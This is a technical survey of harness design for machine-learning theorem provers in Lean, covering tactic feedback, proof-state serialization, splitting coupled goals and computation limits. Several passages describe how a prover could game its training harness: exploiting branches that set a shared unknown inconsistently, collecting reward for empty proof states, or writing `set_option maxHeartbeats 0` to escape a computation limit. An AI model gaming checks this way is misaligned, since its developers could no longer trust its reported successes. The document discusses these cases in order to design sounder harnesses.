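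Poiroux proposes getting feedback during a proof without tactic mode. The client uses command mode to send the theorem with its first tactic, then with its first two, and so on. If the REPL reruns every tactic each time, a ten-step proof takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 tactic runs. Poiroux's experimental version of the REPL recognizes the part it has already processed and runs only the new tactic, which reduces the total to ten. Poiroux says this approach avoids the buggy parts of tactic mode. Because Lean reports an unfinished proof as an error, the harness must distinguish "unsolved goals" from a failed tactic.

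### Keeping part of a failed proof

A prover can also write a whole proof and keep the valid part if Lean rejects it. The harness for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (2024) truncated a failed proof at the first error, added the proof state at that point as a comment, and asked the model to resume from there. This let the model write whole proofs but recover from errors at the level of a single tactic.

The first error may come well after the first mistake, however. Consider this attempt at the running example:

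```lean
theorem small_x : ∃ x : Nat, 2 * x + 5 ≤ 10 := by
  apply Exists.intro
  case w => exact 3
  decide
```

Lean accepts the 3 and reports an error at `decide`, because 11 ≤ 10 is false. If the harness truncates the proof there, it discards `decide`, which was the right tactic, and keeps the incorrect 3, so no continuation can succeed. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 combined truncation with a tree search, RMaxTS, that could also return to earlier points.

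In figures collected by Kim and Yun, the reinforcement-learning version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solves 48.8% of miniF2F's test problems when it generates 64 whole proofs per problem, and 55.0% with RMaxTS search and a budget of 3,200. On ProofNet, the scores are 17.4% and 21.5%. The search used a far larger budget, so the improvement can't be attributed to truncation alone.

Sketching divides a proof into steps differently, because the prover chooses in advance which parts to leave open. In the experiment that produced *Pantograph*'s 28.4% on miniF2F, GPT-4o wrote each proof in ordinary language and then sketched it in Lean, leaving gaps for `aesop`, `simp` and `linarith` to try to fill. The developers also tried o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It could return only one sketch and reached 16.0%, slightly more than GPT-4o's 14.7% with one sketch.

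The sketches almost always had fewer than ten gaps, but a proof succeeds only if every gap is filled. If a sketch has five gaps and the automatic tactics have an 80% chance of filling each one, the whole proof succeeds about a third of the time. When the automatic tactics are weak, the prover therefore has to plan in smaller steps.

In *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor results of early sketching systems in Lean to weak automation. The technique originally relied on `sledgehammer`, a powerful proof-finding tool in Isabelle, and they argue that Lean's `aesop` searches less effectively. In their system, DSP+, one model plans the proof, a second writes the sketch, and a third, BFS-Prover, suggests single tactics for a stronger search that fills each gap.

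Without any further training, DSP+ solved 79.5% of miniF2F's test problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and 80.7% with a different planning model. It also proved the 2019 olympiad problem that Kim and Yun's prover failed to solve. These results show that a system can plan a proof in large steps and prove it in small ones. The gap between DSP+'s scores and Pantograph's 28.4% is weak evidence about interfaces, because DSP+ used newer models and hundreds of times as many attempts.

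DSP+ also handles errors differently from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. If a claim in the sketch is badly written, the software comments out that line and the later lines that depend on it. If the claim is fine but a line of its proof fails, it replaces the failed line and its dependents with `sorry`. It keeps the rest, including sound work after the error that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's truncation would have discarded.

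*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) used the same model to compare two approaches to proving that programs meet their specifications. On a pilot set, directly repairing failed Lean proofs had a pass rate of 46.2%, while a system that split the task into subgoals reached 69.2%. The splitting system also included a separate proof reviser and more detailed diagnostics, so splitting accounts for only part of the gain. On a larger benchmark, splitting plus the reviser solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. Preliminary results on tasks from a real code repository were weak.

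### Whole proofs with a reward for each tactic

The systems above change how the prover searches. Kim and Yun keep whole-proof generation but change how training assigns credit, scoring each tactic as well as the whole proof.

The harness sampled four proofs for each of 10,000 theorems drawn from the training data of the prover STP-Lean. Every tactic in a passing proof scored 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error scored −0.05 and the rest scored −0.1. The harness subtracted the group's average verdict from each score and added the result to the GRPO advantage at each tactic's first token.

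The table works this out for a group in which one of the four proofs is correct, so the average verdict is 0.25.

| Position in the proof | From the verdict | From the tactic | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a tactic in the correct proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| First token of a tactic before the error in a failed proof | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| First token of the failing tactic, or of a later one | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |
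| Any other token in a failed proof | −0.58 | none | −0.58 |

Kim and Yun describe the accepted tactics as verified reasoning steps, but when a proof fails, the method still pushes the prover away from them. It pushes harder than ordinary GRPO would, with −0.88 instead of −0.58 at the first token. The values for tactics that Lean accepted and tactics that it rejected differ by only 0.05.

The method makes a clearer difference when all four proofs fail. Ordinary GRPO then gives every token an advantage of zero, but this method still gives the tactics −0.05 or −0.1, so the prover learns what to do less often even from theorems it cannot yet prove.

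Kim and Yun also trained STP-Lean with parts of the method removed. All the scores below allow 64 attempts per problem.

| Training | miniF2F test | ProofNet test |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Verdict only (GRPO) | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Verdict and tactic scores | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| Both, with later tactics not counted as errors | 58.2% | 18.3% |
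| Both, with one penalty for all tactics in failed proofs | 58.7% | 18.1% |
| Both, without subtracting the group average | 57.4% | 18.3% |
| Both, with tactic scores on every token | 57.8% | 18.1% |
| Both, with tactic scores on the last token | 57.5% | 17.7% |

GRPO is the fair comparison because both models had extra training. At 64 attempts, tactic scores add 1.3 percentage points on miniF2F, or about three of its 244 test problems, and nothing on ProofNet. At 32 attempts, they add 1.4 points on miniF2F and 1.2 on ProofNet. Kim and Yun repeated the experiment with a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and at 64 attempts the method beat GRPO by 0.4 points on miniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet. Most of the differences favor tactic scores, but they are small. The paper's error margins, often around half a point, appear to come from repeated tests of one trained model, and results might vary more between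 training runs.

The choice of token seems to matter. Kim and Yun suggest that the first token works best because it usually names the tactic, such as `intro` or `apply`, and so determines the kind of step. Using separate penalties matters less. On miniF2F with 32 attempts, a single penalty for every tactic in a failed proof did slightly better than the main method (57.7% against 57.1%), though it did worse on ProofNet. The two penalties differ by only 0.05, so a large effect would be surprising.

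The rule about the first error has the same weakness as truncation. In the attempt that chose 3, `case w => exact 3` would receive the milder penalty and `decide` would receive the harsher one, although `decide` was the right tactic and 3 was the wrong number. The rule also penalizes sound steps that follow an unrelated error, which DSP+ would keep. Still, removing the rule lowered the scores, possibly because a model writes from left to right, so later steps often depend on earlier ones.

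Kim and Yun acknowledge that their scores can't identify accepted steps that make no progress. To identify them, a harness would need an estimate of how likely each remaining goal is to be provable, which Lean does not supply.

### What strong provers use

Strong provers have succeeded with steps of quite different sizes. BFS-Prover-V2 writes one tactic at a time, and its developers, Xin, Zheng and colleagues, report scores of 95.08% on miniF2F and 41.4% on ProofNet. They describe the miniF2F score as level with the best whole-proof models. They say whole-proof models use more computation and tend to write unnatural proofs with deeply nested `have` statements.

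BFS-Prover-V2 reaches 95% on miniF2F by combining single-tactic steps with a planner that breaks a theorem into subgoals. Its developers report that tree search alone beats the previous best single-tactic prover by 10.3 points, and that adding the planner raises the gain to 19.3, so the larger steps account for about nine points. A score this high also leaves little room for miniF2F to show which approach is better.

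Leanstral 1.5 works by editing files. Mistral AI reports that, with eight attempts per problem on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, it solved 44 problems when each attempt could use 50,000 tokens, 244 at 200,000, 493 at one million, and 587 at four million. A larger token limit allows both more exchanges with Lean and more thinking between them, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. For an agent like this, the size of one edit probably matters less than how many times it can revise.

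Comparisons between published systems are a poor guide to the best step size because the systems count their budgets differently. A whole-proof budget counts complete proofs, while a tree-search budget usually counts expansions, each of which generates new tactics to try. Kim and Yun's 59.2% result used 64 proofs per problem. They compare it with 58.5% for InternLM2.5-StepProver, a tree-search system with a budget of 4 × 32 × 600, or 76,800 expansions, but warn that the two budgets count different things.

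### Tactics as human knowledge

Even single tactics differ in how much work they do. `intro` does little more than name a variable or an assumption, while `nlinarith` searches for a proof of an inequality and may replace a page of algebra. The people who wrote these tactics decided how much a prover can do in one step.

A 1960 olympiad problem in Kim and Yun's paper shows how a prover can build on a human-written tactic by giving it a problem the tactic can solve. The task includes proving that x < 45/8. The original STP-Lean model cleared a fraction and called the tactic `nlinarith`, which failed. After training with tactic scores, the model assumed that x ≥ 45/8, used `nlinarith` to derive an inequality that contradicted one of the hypotheses, and finished the proof.

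This dependence remains even when a prover learns without human proofs. *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (Bansal and colleagues, 2019) used HOList, the early harness for HOL Light, to train such a prover. It explored by trying premises that resembled the goal, and it outperformed provers trained only on human proofs, but its moves came from a fixed list of HOL Light tactics. In *TacticZero* (Wu and colleagues, 2021), a prover for the proof assistant HOL4 learned from scratch which goal to work on, which tactic to apply and what arguments to give it, but people had again chosen the list of tactics.

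The comparison with AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, is only partly right. The rules of chess define the legal moves without showing how to play well, but a list of tactics includes a lot of human knowledge about how to prove theorems, since people wrote each tactic because it had proved useful. Lean provers that write free text are less restricted than those that choose from a fixed list. They can supply a complete proof term, combine tactics in new ways, or, if the harness accepts whole files, define new tactics.

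## Saving, restoring and splitting a proof state

A prover that works one tactic at a time often has to return to an earlier proof state, either to leave a dead end or to try a more promising branch, and the harness has to supply that state. The harness also has to treat a state with several goals as either one problem or several. If it separates goals that share a metavariable, it can report a false theorem as proved.

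### What a saved state must contain

A saved proof state has to include the filled metavariables as well as the open goals. In the theorem about 2x + 5 ≤ 10, the tactic `case w => exact 2` leaves the single goal `2 * 2 + 5 ≤ 10`. A harness could give Lean that printed goal as a new theorem, and `decide` would prove it, but this would only prove that 9 ≤ 10. To prove the original theorem, Lean also needs the earlier assignments, which fill the first goal with `Exists.intro` and `?w` with 2.

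Each metavariable has a type, which limits what can fill it. Stanford Centaur (2024), the Stanford centre that hosts Pantograph's code, gives the example of a picnic with five dishes, where the type of the goal `?Letty` allows only soup or bread. A metavariable also has its own local context, the variables and hypotheses that its value may mention. The order of steps therefore matters, as Limperg and From (2023) point out in *Aesop*, their paper on Lean's proof-search tactic of that name. If a prover creates `?w` before splitting the proof into cases, the value of `?w` cannot use the hypotheses that the split introduces.

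A tactic's effect also depends on the Lean environment, the open namespaces, and options such as Lean's limit on computation. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) describes a tool and a data set built on the Lean REPL. The data set lists each file's imports and each theorem's open namespaces, because the proof steps alone do not include them.

### Three ways to return to a state

The fastest method is to keep every state in the memory of a running Lean process. LeanDojo and the Lean REPL do this and give each state a number. Lean is a functional language, so a new state can share most of its data with the old one, and keeping the old one takes almost no time. But memory use grows with the search, and other processes can't use the numbers to retrieve the states.

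In LeanDojo, if the Lean process runs out of memory, every state number that the client holds becomes useless. After a timeout, LeanDojo stops waiting for the tactic but leaves Lean running it, so a client that kept using the same session could mistake the late reply for the answer to its next request. Closing the session prevents this by killing the Lean process, but it also destroys all the saved states.

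Another method is to store only the text of the tactics and replay them from the start. The text takes up a few hundred characters per state, survives any crash, and works on any machine that has the same Lean project, but replaying it takes time. Suppose a prover has ten accepted tactics and tries eight possibilities for the eleventh. Lean runs eight tactics if it starts from a saved state, but 88 if the harness replays the proof before each try. If one of the accepted tactics takes 30 seconds, replaying it adds four minutes over the eight tries. Replay can also fail where the original run succeeded, for example if a tactic that barely met its time limit runs again on a busier machine.

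The third method, serialization, writes the proof state to a file or a message. Lean can then restore the state without rerunning the earlier tactics, even after the process that created it has ended.

| Method | Storage | Time to return to a state | Where the state can be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live process | Memory for every state kept | Almost none | Only in that process |
| Replay | The text of the tactics | Every earlier tactic runs again | Any machine with the same project |
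| Serialization | One file or message per state | Writing, moving and loading the data | Any machine with the same imports |

A harness can combine these methods, for instance by keeping recent states in memory and replaying older ones only if the search returns to them.

### Pickling in the Lean REPL

The Lean REPL calls its form of serialization pickling, after a similar feature in Python. In the REPL session for the running example, proof state 1 was the one that `apply Exists.intro` produced, with `?w` still open. To save it, the client would send:

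```json
{"pickleTo": "small_x.olean", "proofState": 1}
```

A different REPL process could then load the file:

```json
{"unpickleProofStateFrom": "small_x.olean"}
```

The new process returns its own number for the state, and the client can continue with `case w => exact 2`. Similar commands save and load a whole Lean environment.

An `.olean` file is the compiled form in which Lean stores its libraries. According to the REPL's documentation on Reservoir, pickling records in the file only what has changed relative to the imports. If a client has imported Mathlib and added three lemmas, the file contains the lemmas but not Mathlib. This keeps most files small, and Lean can load them quickly by memory mapping, in which the operating system makes a file available as if it were already in memory.

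The drawback is that the file is incomplete without its imports. According to the documentation, a pickled state should work on another machine if the same imports are available there. In practice, the imports must be the same versions, because a later Mathlib may have renamed or changed a definition that the state uses.

The REPL is also known not to save and restore scoped notations (notations that work only while a particular namespace is open) correctly when a client creates them during a session. A tactic that uses such a notation could therefore work in the original process but fail in the restored one, and during training the prover would be penalized for a pickling fault.

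### Aristotle's stateless requests

Harmonic used serialization to spread a single search by its prover Aristotle over many machines. The search tries a very large number of tactics, which Harmonic runs through a modified version of the Lean REPL that can export a state from one process and import it into another. Achim, Best and colleagues (2025) report in *Aristotle* that the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

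Harmonic's *Running Lean at Scale* describes a version that came before the stateless design, in which each state stayed on the disk of the machine that had produced it. The client held a reference containing the names of the file and the machine, so it had to keep returning to that machine. As a result, work was unevenly spread across machines. A client that lost its connection had to find its old machine again. Harmonic was also renting preemptible machines, which are cheap because the cloud provider can take them back at any time, and losing a machine meant losing the states stored on it.

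The next version no longer tied a client to one machine. Compressing a state to about 8% of its original size made it practical to send the whole state back to the client. The client includes it in the next request, along with the tactic to run. Any machine can import the state, run the tactic, and return the new states. If that machine becomes unavailable partway through, another can process the same request.

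Harmonic calls this design "semantically stateless", meaning the Lean machines do not have to keep any state between requests. Each machine presumably still needs its own copy of Mathlib, because Harmonic's REPL derives from the community version, whose pickled states leave out the imports.

The states still take up space, but on the client. If an uncompressed state occupied 10 megabytes, a client that kept 10,000 compressed ones would need 8 gigabytes of memory. Every request must also send the state over the network, and the receiving machine has to decompress and import it before running the tactic. Harmonic reports that memory use can become a problem in long-running processes but gives no timings for the transfers.

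Its engineers have proposed storing the states on the router, the machine that distributes the requests, and preferably sending each request to a Lean machine that already holds the relevant state. That would recover some of the speed of a live process without making the search depend on any one machine.

### Splitting a state into separate goals

Many tactics leave more than one goal. Kripner and colleagues give the example of proving that nm = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. The tactic `cases n <;> cases m` splits the proof by whether each number is zero, which leaves four goals. If the harness treats these as one state, most tactics act only on the first goal, so the prover cannot start on the fourth until it has closed the other three, even if the fourth is the hardest. If the prover finds three ways to close the first goal, it may also attempt the same remaining goals three times.

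Treating the goals as independent gives an and-or tree. To prove a goal, the prover needs one tactic that works (the "or"). For a tactic to work, the prover has to prove every goal that it leaves (the "and"). If *t*(*g*) is the set of goals that tactic *t* leaves when applied to goal *g*, then:

$$\mathrm{proved}(g)=\bigvee_{t}\;\bigwedge_{g'\in t(g)}\mathrm{proved}(g')$$

A tactic that leaves no goals satisfies the condition immediately. The search can now work on the four goals in any order, or in parallel on four machines.

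A harness can also reuse a proof if it meets the same goal twice, but it then needs a rule for when two goals are the same. Achim and colleagues treat two states as equal if their goals, their local contexts and the names of their local variables match. The names matter because tactics refer to hypotheses by name. LeanDojo's code compares only the printed text, which can be the same for different states. Even under the stricter rule, some tactics, including `aesop`, can behave differently in two states that count as equal, because these tactics depend on information outside the state.

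Splitting also helps with training. Harmonic trains Aristotle on proofs of goals that arose during a search, treating each goal as if it had been the original theorem. In principle, the prover can then learn from a search that never reaches a complete proof.

Separate goals are easier to rule out, too. For each state with a single goal, Aristotle's search can also try to prove the goal's negation. In the running example, Lean would accept 3 as a choice even though it leads to a dead end, but the prover could then prove that 2 * 3 + 5 ≤ 10 is false and abandon the branch. Ruling out several goals that share an unknown would be harder, because the prover would have to show that no value of the unknown satisfies all of them.

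A search over an and-or tree also has to decide which of a tactic's goals to work on first. Aristotle's search starts with the goal that looks hardest, because a single unprovable goal makes the tactic useless.

AlphaProof appears to follow similar reasoning. In *AlphaProof Paper*, domrigby summarizes a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of AlphaProof's developers. By this second-hand account, AlphaProof's search tree has a "product node" for tactics that leave several subproofs. The prover must complete all of them, and the node passes back the reward of the hardest. Suppose the reward is the negative depth of the proof, as in NanoProof, and two goals need three and eight more steps. The node's value is then −8. Adding the values instead would give −11, and the prover would learn to avoid splitting a problem even when the parts were easier.

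### When goals share an unknown

The and-or tree assumes that solving one goal has no effect on the others. *Pantograph* shows how this assumption fails with the theorem 2 ≤ 5. The transitivity lemma, `Nat.le_trans`, proves it by way of a number z between 2 and 5. If the prover applies the lemma without choosing z, Lean leaves three goals:

```
⊢ 2 ≤ ?z
⊢ ?z ≤ 5
⊢ Nat
```

Any of the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5 would do. Suppose the harness gives the first two goals to different machines. One sets z to 7 and proves 2 ≤ 7, while the other sets z to 0 and proves 0 ≤ 5. Both finish, but they have not proved the theorem, because z cannot be both 7 and 0.

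The statement 2 ≤ 5 is true, but the same method would also "prove" 5 ≤ 2, since one branch could show 5 ≤ 7 and the other 0 ≤ 2. These branches can't be combined into a valid proof term, so a kernel check of the full proof would catch the mistake. But if the harness gave the reward as soon as both branches were finished, it would train the prover to exploit the error.

A harness can also be too strict. If it keeps the first machine's choice of 7, the second goal becomes 7 ≤ 5, which is false. The search might then abandon transitivity, even though the only mistake was the choice of 7.

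When a Pantograph client chooses one of several coupled goals to solve first, a setting called automatic mode determines what happens to the others. By default the setting is on, and they move into the next proof state along with any new goals. When it is off, the next state contains only the goals that the latest tactic created. The other unsolved goals become dormant, meaning they no longer appear in the current state.

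*Pantograph* works through the example with automatic mode off. The client begins with the unknown number and sets it to 3:

```
Goals in the current state            Next action
2 ≤ 5                                 apply Nat.le_trans
2 ≤ ?z,   ?z ≤ 5,   ?z : Nat          exact 3, applied to ?z
(none)                                goal.continue
2 ≤ 3,   3 ≤ 5                        decide, applied to each
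```

The tactic `exact 3` leaves no new goals, so the state is empty, although the theorem is still unproved. The command `goal.continue` brings back the two dormant goals, which now contain 3 in place of `?z`. They no longer affect each other, so the client can solve them separately.

The empty state in the third line does not mean the proof is finished, because with automatic mode off, the client has to keep track of dormant goals itself. A harness whose reward function treated every empty state as a finished proof would reward `exact 3`, and equally `exact 9`, before the prover had proved either inequality.

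### Copying coupled goals or keeping them together

Aesop must handle the same problem inside Lean. It uses best-first search, which moves between branches, so it has to keep several values for z at once. Limperg and From explain that the problem would be simple in a depth-first search, which could try one value and erase it before trying the next.

Aesop copies the goals that a choice affects. Suppose the goals are 2 ≤ `?z` and `?z` ≤ 5. If a step proves the first by setting z to 7, Aesop adds 7 ≤ 5 as a new goal below that step, and the branch remains unproved. Another branch can set z to 3, which makes the copy 3 ≤ 5. If the search starts with the second goal and proves it by setting z to 0, the copy is 2 ≤ 0. Each branch has its own value for z and counts as proved only if that value also satisfies the copied goal.

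In an ordinary and-or tree, the search would need separate proofs of 2 ≤ `?z` and `?z` ≤ 5. With copying, a complete proof of either one is enough, because it includes the other. The same holds for longer chains. If one goal shares an unknown with a second, and the second shares a different unknown with a third, a complete proof of the third contains copies of the other two.

Copying requires every step to either assign the shared metavariable or leave it in at least one new goal. If a step drops the metavariable, the search may never create the necessary copy. Limperg and From found that banning such steps entirely was too strict for some uses. Similarly, if a bug in a tactic discards a metavariable, Pantograph cannot detect the loss until the end of the proof.

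Copying can also create a cycle. The lemma that every number is at most itself closes 2 ≤ `?z` by setting `?z` to 2, and the copied goal then becomes 2 ≤ 5, the original theorem. A search that merges equal states would link this goal back to the initial state. Achim and colleagues therefore require a finished proof to contain no cycles, so that a goal can't be used in its own proof.

Aristotle avoids copying by leaving some states unsplit. If none of the goals contains a metavariable, it creates a separate state for each; otherwise it keeps them all together. But it always separates goals that come from a `sorry`, so it does not allow those goals to contain metavariables.

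LeanTree splits more finely, keeping goals together only if a shared metavariable connects them. Suppose a state contains the three goals from the 2 ≤ 5 example and two unrelated ones. Aristotle's rule would keep all five in one state. LeanTree would make three states, one for the coupled group and one for each of the others. Once the prover chose a value for z, LeanTree could split the group as well. Kripner and colleagues say that Evariste, an earlier prover for Lean 3, already kept coupled goals together, but its released code does not run.

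Human proofs don't always fit this structure. For their data set, Kripner and colleagues converted existing proofs into trees, replayed each tree from its root and left out any that failed. They obtained 74,706 trees from Mathlib but could not convert 23.0% of its tactic proofs. The tactics `calc` and `conv` caused 28.6% of the problems. A prover trained on these trees will therefore get fewer examples of those two styles than Mathlib contains.

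### Joining branches from different machines

Splitting a proof state lets several machines work on one theorem, but the finished branches then have to be combined. Pantograph's developers say it cannot combine branches that were finished on different machines, and they describe the problem as algorithmically difficult.

Each machine has its own copy of the unfinished proof. When a machine solves its goal, it fills in that part of its copy and leaves the other goal as a hole. The harness therefore has to combine the assignments from both copies into one proof term and make sure they agree.

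The Lean REPL had the same problem within a single process. Kripner and colleagues explain that a later version of the REPL had the kernel check the whole proof term after every tactic. If the prover had used `have k := sorry` to separate a claim from the rest of the proof, the check on either branch always treated the other as unfinished, so it failed even if the prover had solved both. LeanTree instead checks only the terms that the latest tactic added.

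Joining the branches as text is simpler. When Aristotle's search succeeds, it writes the proof as a self-contained Lean file, which Lean runs as a final check. For the theorem 2 ≤ 5, each machine would only have to return `decide`, provided the search had set z to 3 before sending out the two goals.

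## Timeouts and heartbeats: how limits select proofs

The limits a harness puts on Lean's work affect what the prover learns, because an attempt that reaches a limit during training usually counts as a failure.

### What a harness can limit

Most harnesses limit clock time, but the effect depends on whether the limit applies to each tactic, each proof, or each theorem. Suppose a proof has ten tactics that take eight seconds each. It passes a limit of 10 seconds per tactic but fails a limit of 60 seconds per proof, because the whole check takes 80 seconds. A limit of 10 minutes per theorem allows enough time for this proof, but it also covers every failed attempt and usually the time the prover spends writing tactics. The same prover can therefore score higher on faster hardware under a theorem limit.

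LeanDojo's default timeout of 600 seconds applies to each interaction, whereas Yang and colleagues' 2023 evaluation allowed 600 seconds for all the work on a theorem. With only the default timeout, a search program could spend ten hours on 60 tactics that never finish.

Enforcing a clock limit from inside Lean has been difficult. Aniva (2024), one of Pantograph's developers, asked for a simple way to do it on the Lean community's forum, and another Lean developer replied that this was a long-standing open issue. A harness can always kill the Lean process from outside, but it must then start a new one and reload Mathlib. Lean's current API documentation describes a way to stop without killing the process, in which the elaborator's recursive functions regularly check for a request to stop.

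Harnesses can limit memory too. LeanDojo starts Lean with options that cap memory and the number of threads. Dardjonova (2025), in *limiting memory used by Lean*, reported that Lean 4.21.0 rejected the memory option as an unknown setting, so anyone who relies on it should test it after an upgrade. A container can enforce a memory limit independently of Lean.

Lean itself limits recursion depth, the number of function calls nested inside one another. A proof that makes Lean unfold a definition repeatedly can reach this limit well before it runs out of time. A harness may also limit the number of calls an agent makes. One experiment with the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) allowed 300 seconds and 30 calls.

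### What a heartbeat measures

Lean's own limit on computation is measured in heartbeats. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained on the forum in reply to Dorais (2021, *Heartbeats*) that the unit counts small object allocations, in thousands. Lean makes one of these allocations whenever it reserves a little memory, for example to build part of an expression.

`maxHeartbeats` defaults to 200,000, which allows 200 million small allocations. When a proof exceeds this limit, Lean reports a "(deterministic) timeout" and the operation it was performing.

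According to de Moura, Lean resets its heartbeat counter before every command, such as a definition or a theorem, so breaking a long proof into lemmas helps. A theorem that needs 300,000 heartbeats fails under the default limit, but the same argument can pass as two lemmas that need 150,000 each. A prover that writes whole files can therefore get more computation by writing more lemmas.

Tactic mode can spread the work in a similar way. Lean's documentation describes a function that lets an outside program run elaborator code and restarts the heartbeat count on each call. If an interface runs every tactic through this function, each tactic gets its own budget. Three tactics that need 90,000 heartbeats each would all pass, but the assembled theorem would need about 270,000 and fail. A harness should check the assembled proof, and that check needs a larger limit than the individual tactics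 do.

Lean uses instance synthesis, which Lean's *Instance Synthesis* describes as a recursive search procedure, to find facts that users rarely write out, such as that the real numbers form a field. Lean counts heartbeats for this search separately and limits them with `synthInstance.maxHeartbeats`, so a proof can time out there even when the main budget is large.

### Heartbeats compared with seconds

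Heartbeats are more reproducible than seconds because a tactic takes longer to run on a busy processor but still makes roughly the same number of allocations. A proof that uses 150,000 heartbeats on an idle laptop should use about as many on a crowded server, and so stay under a limit of 200,000 on both. With a limit of 15 seconds, the same proof might finish on the laptop but time out on the server.

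Heartbeat counts aren't perfectly stable. Mathlib has a command that runs a tactic ten times and reports the range and standard deviation of its heartbeats. When Lean reuses the result of an earlier step, it restores that step's heartbeat count, but the total is only approximate, according to Lean's documentation.

A new version of the library can change the heartbeat count much more. The tactic `simp` simplifies a goal by rewriting it with a large set of library lemmas, and Mathlib's contributors keep adding to that set. Mathlib's documentation therefore advises against setting the lowest limit that works, because an unrelated change could later push the proof over it. Its tool for measuring heartbeats suggests the smallest sufficient limit of the form 200,000 × 2ᵏ. For a proof that uses 450,000 heartbeats, it would suggest 800,000.

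Heartbeats also don't measure some kinds of work. A calculation that allocates no memory doesn't add to the count, however long it runs, and neither does time spent waiting for a disk or another program. Each thread has its own counter, so work that Lean passes to another thread may not count against the limit. De Moura gives the example of a program that allocates a few very large arrays, which uses few heartbeats but a lot of memory. A program that repeatedly allocates and frees small objects uses many heartbeats but little memory.

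Lean checks the heartbeat counter only when the running code calls a particular function. In the thread that Aniva started, another developer explained that a heartbeat limit works if the code makes this call often enough. A badly written tactic might not, so a harness that limits heartbeats still needs a clock limit as a backup.

Changing a setting also doesn't always have the expected effect. In *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, Robert (2025) raised the limit to one million on the command line and one billion in the file, but `simp` still failed with a message that gave the limit as 200,000. In *maxHeartbeats issue when migrating from v4.13.0 to v4.14.0*, Qian (2024) tested a proof-search program on thousands of cases, each limited to 51,200 heartbeats. In Lean 4.13.0, the program could catch a timeout and move on to the next case. In 4.14.0, the same code stopped with an error, so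 one slow case could end the whole evaluation.

### When a proof changes its own limit

A Lean file can change the heartbeat limit with one line:

```lean
set_option maxHeartbeats 0 in
theorem small_x : ∃ x : Nat, 2 * x + 5 ≤ 10 := by
  exact ⟨2, by decide⟩
```

Setting `maxHeartbeats` to zero removes the limit, and adding `in` restricts the change to the next declaration. Without `in`, the setting also applies to later declarations. In *What happened to `set_option maxHeartbeats` in v4.25.0?*, Nick_adfor (2025) asked about a message that flagged the form without `in`. A Mathlib developer explained that it was only a style warning, which users could ignore.

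A prover that writes whole files can therefore remove the limit. One attempt can then occupy a processor until some other limit stops it, but a false theorem still can't pass, because the kernel checks the proof. Reinforcement learning could train the prover to remove the limit if files that do so pass more often.

Some harnesses, including LeanDojo, deliberately remove the heartbeat limit. Kim and Yun do this by putting `set_option maxHeartbeats 0` at the top of every training prompt. In both cases, the main limit is then wall-clock time.

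To enforce a heartbeat limit, a harness must reject files that change it. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict Lean's verdicts. When collecting proofs, they gave Lean a budget of 800,000 heartbeats and rejected any file that contained certain words outside comments and text strings, including `sorry`, `axiom` and `unsafe`. But `set_option` is not on their list, so a proof could apparently raise its own heartbeat budget, and only their clock limit would then stop it.

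### How a busy machine changes the reward

Suppose a prover makes four attempts at a theorem, and the harness allows 15 seconds to check each one. Two attempts are correct and take 6 and 14 seconds on an idle processor core. The other two are wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Under GRPO, each correct proof gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

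Suppose other work on the machine slows every check by 25%. The correct proofs then take 7.5 and 17.5 seconds to check, so the second one times out.

| Attempt | Time on an idle core | Advantage | Time under load | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, fast | 6 s | +1.00 | 7.5 s | +1.73 |
| Correct, slow | 14 s | +1.00 | more than 15 s | −0.58 |
| Wrong | any | −1.00 | any | −0.58 |
| Wrong | any | −1.00 | any | −0.58 |

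The prover produced the same four proofs both times. Under load, however, training penalizes the slow correct proof exactly as much as the wrong ones, and it penalizes the wrong ones less than before. A slowdown of just over 7% would have been enough to cause this.

Over many rounds, training favors proofs that check quickly, and how strongly it does so depends on how often the machine is busy. If the slow proof times out half the time, its average advantage is about +0.21, compared with +1.37 for the fast proof. If the slow proof times out more than about 63% of the time, its average advantage is negative.

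A heartbeat limit would also favor proofs that take less computation, but it would do so consistently. If the slow proof needed 180,000 heartbeats, it would pass a limit of 200,000 under any machine load. If it needed 250,000, it would always fail, and the harness builder could discover this by checking the proof once.

### Limits in published systems

Reported limits are hard to compare because they cover different things and because one machine may do more checking in a second than another.

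| Source and use | Limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 evaluation | 10 minutes | All work on one theorem |
| LeanDojo, default in the code | 600 s, no heartbeat limit | One interaction, such as a tactic |
| Kim and Yun, training | 15 s, no heartbeat limit | One whole-proof attempt |
| Milikic and colleagues, main training run | 60 s | One whole-proof attempt |
| Milikic and colleagues, short-limit training run | 13 s | One whole-proof attempt |
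| Milikic and colleagues, comparison of two checking systems | 60 s, then one retry | One proof |
| Milikic and colleagues, final evaluation | 180 s | One proof |
| Milikic and colleagues, collecting benchmark proofs | 180 s and 800,000 heartbeats | One Lean command |
| Qian, testing proof search | 51,200 heartbeats | One test case |
| Mistral AI, Leanstral 1.5 | 50,000 to 4 million tokens | One attempt by an agent |

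Milikic and colleagues allow three times as long in the final evaluation as in their main training run. A slow proof can therefore count as correct in the evaluation even though it would have counted as a failure during training.

### What happens when the limit changes

Kim and Yun trained the prover STP-Lean with limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds per attempt, using their combination of verdicts and tactic scores. The 5-second limit gave the worst results on miniF2F and ProofNet. They explain that even fairly simple proofs often took longer than 5 seconds, so too few attempts earned a reward. The other three limits gave much better results, and 15 seconds gave the best overall balance.

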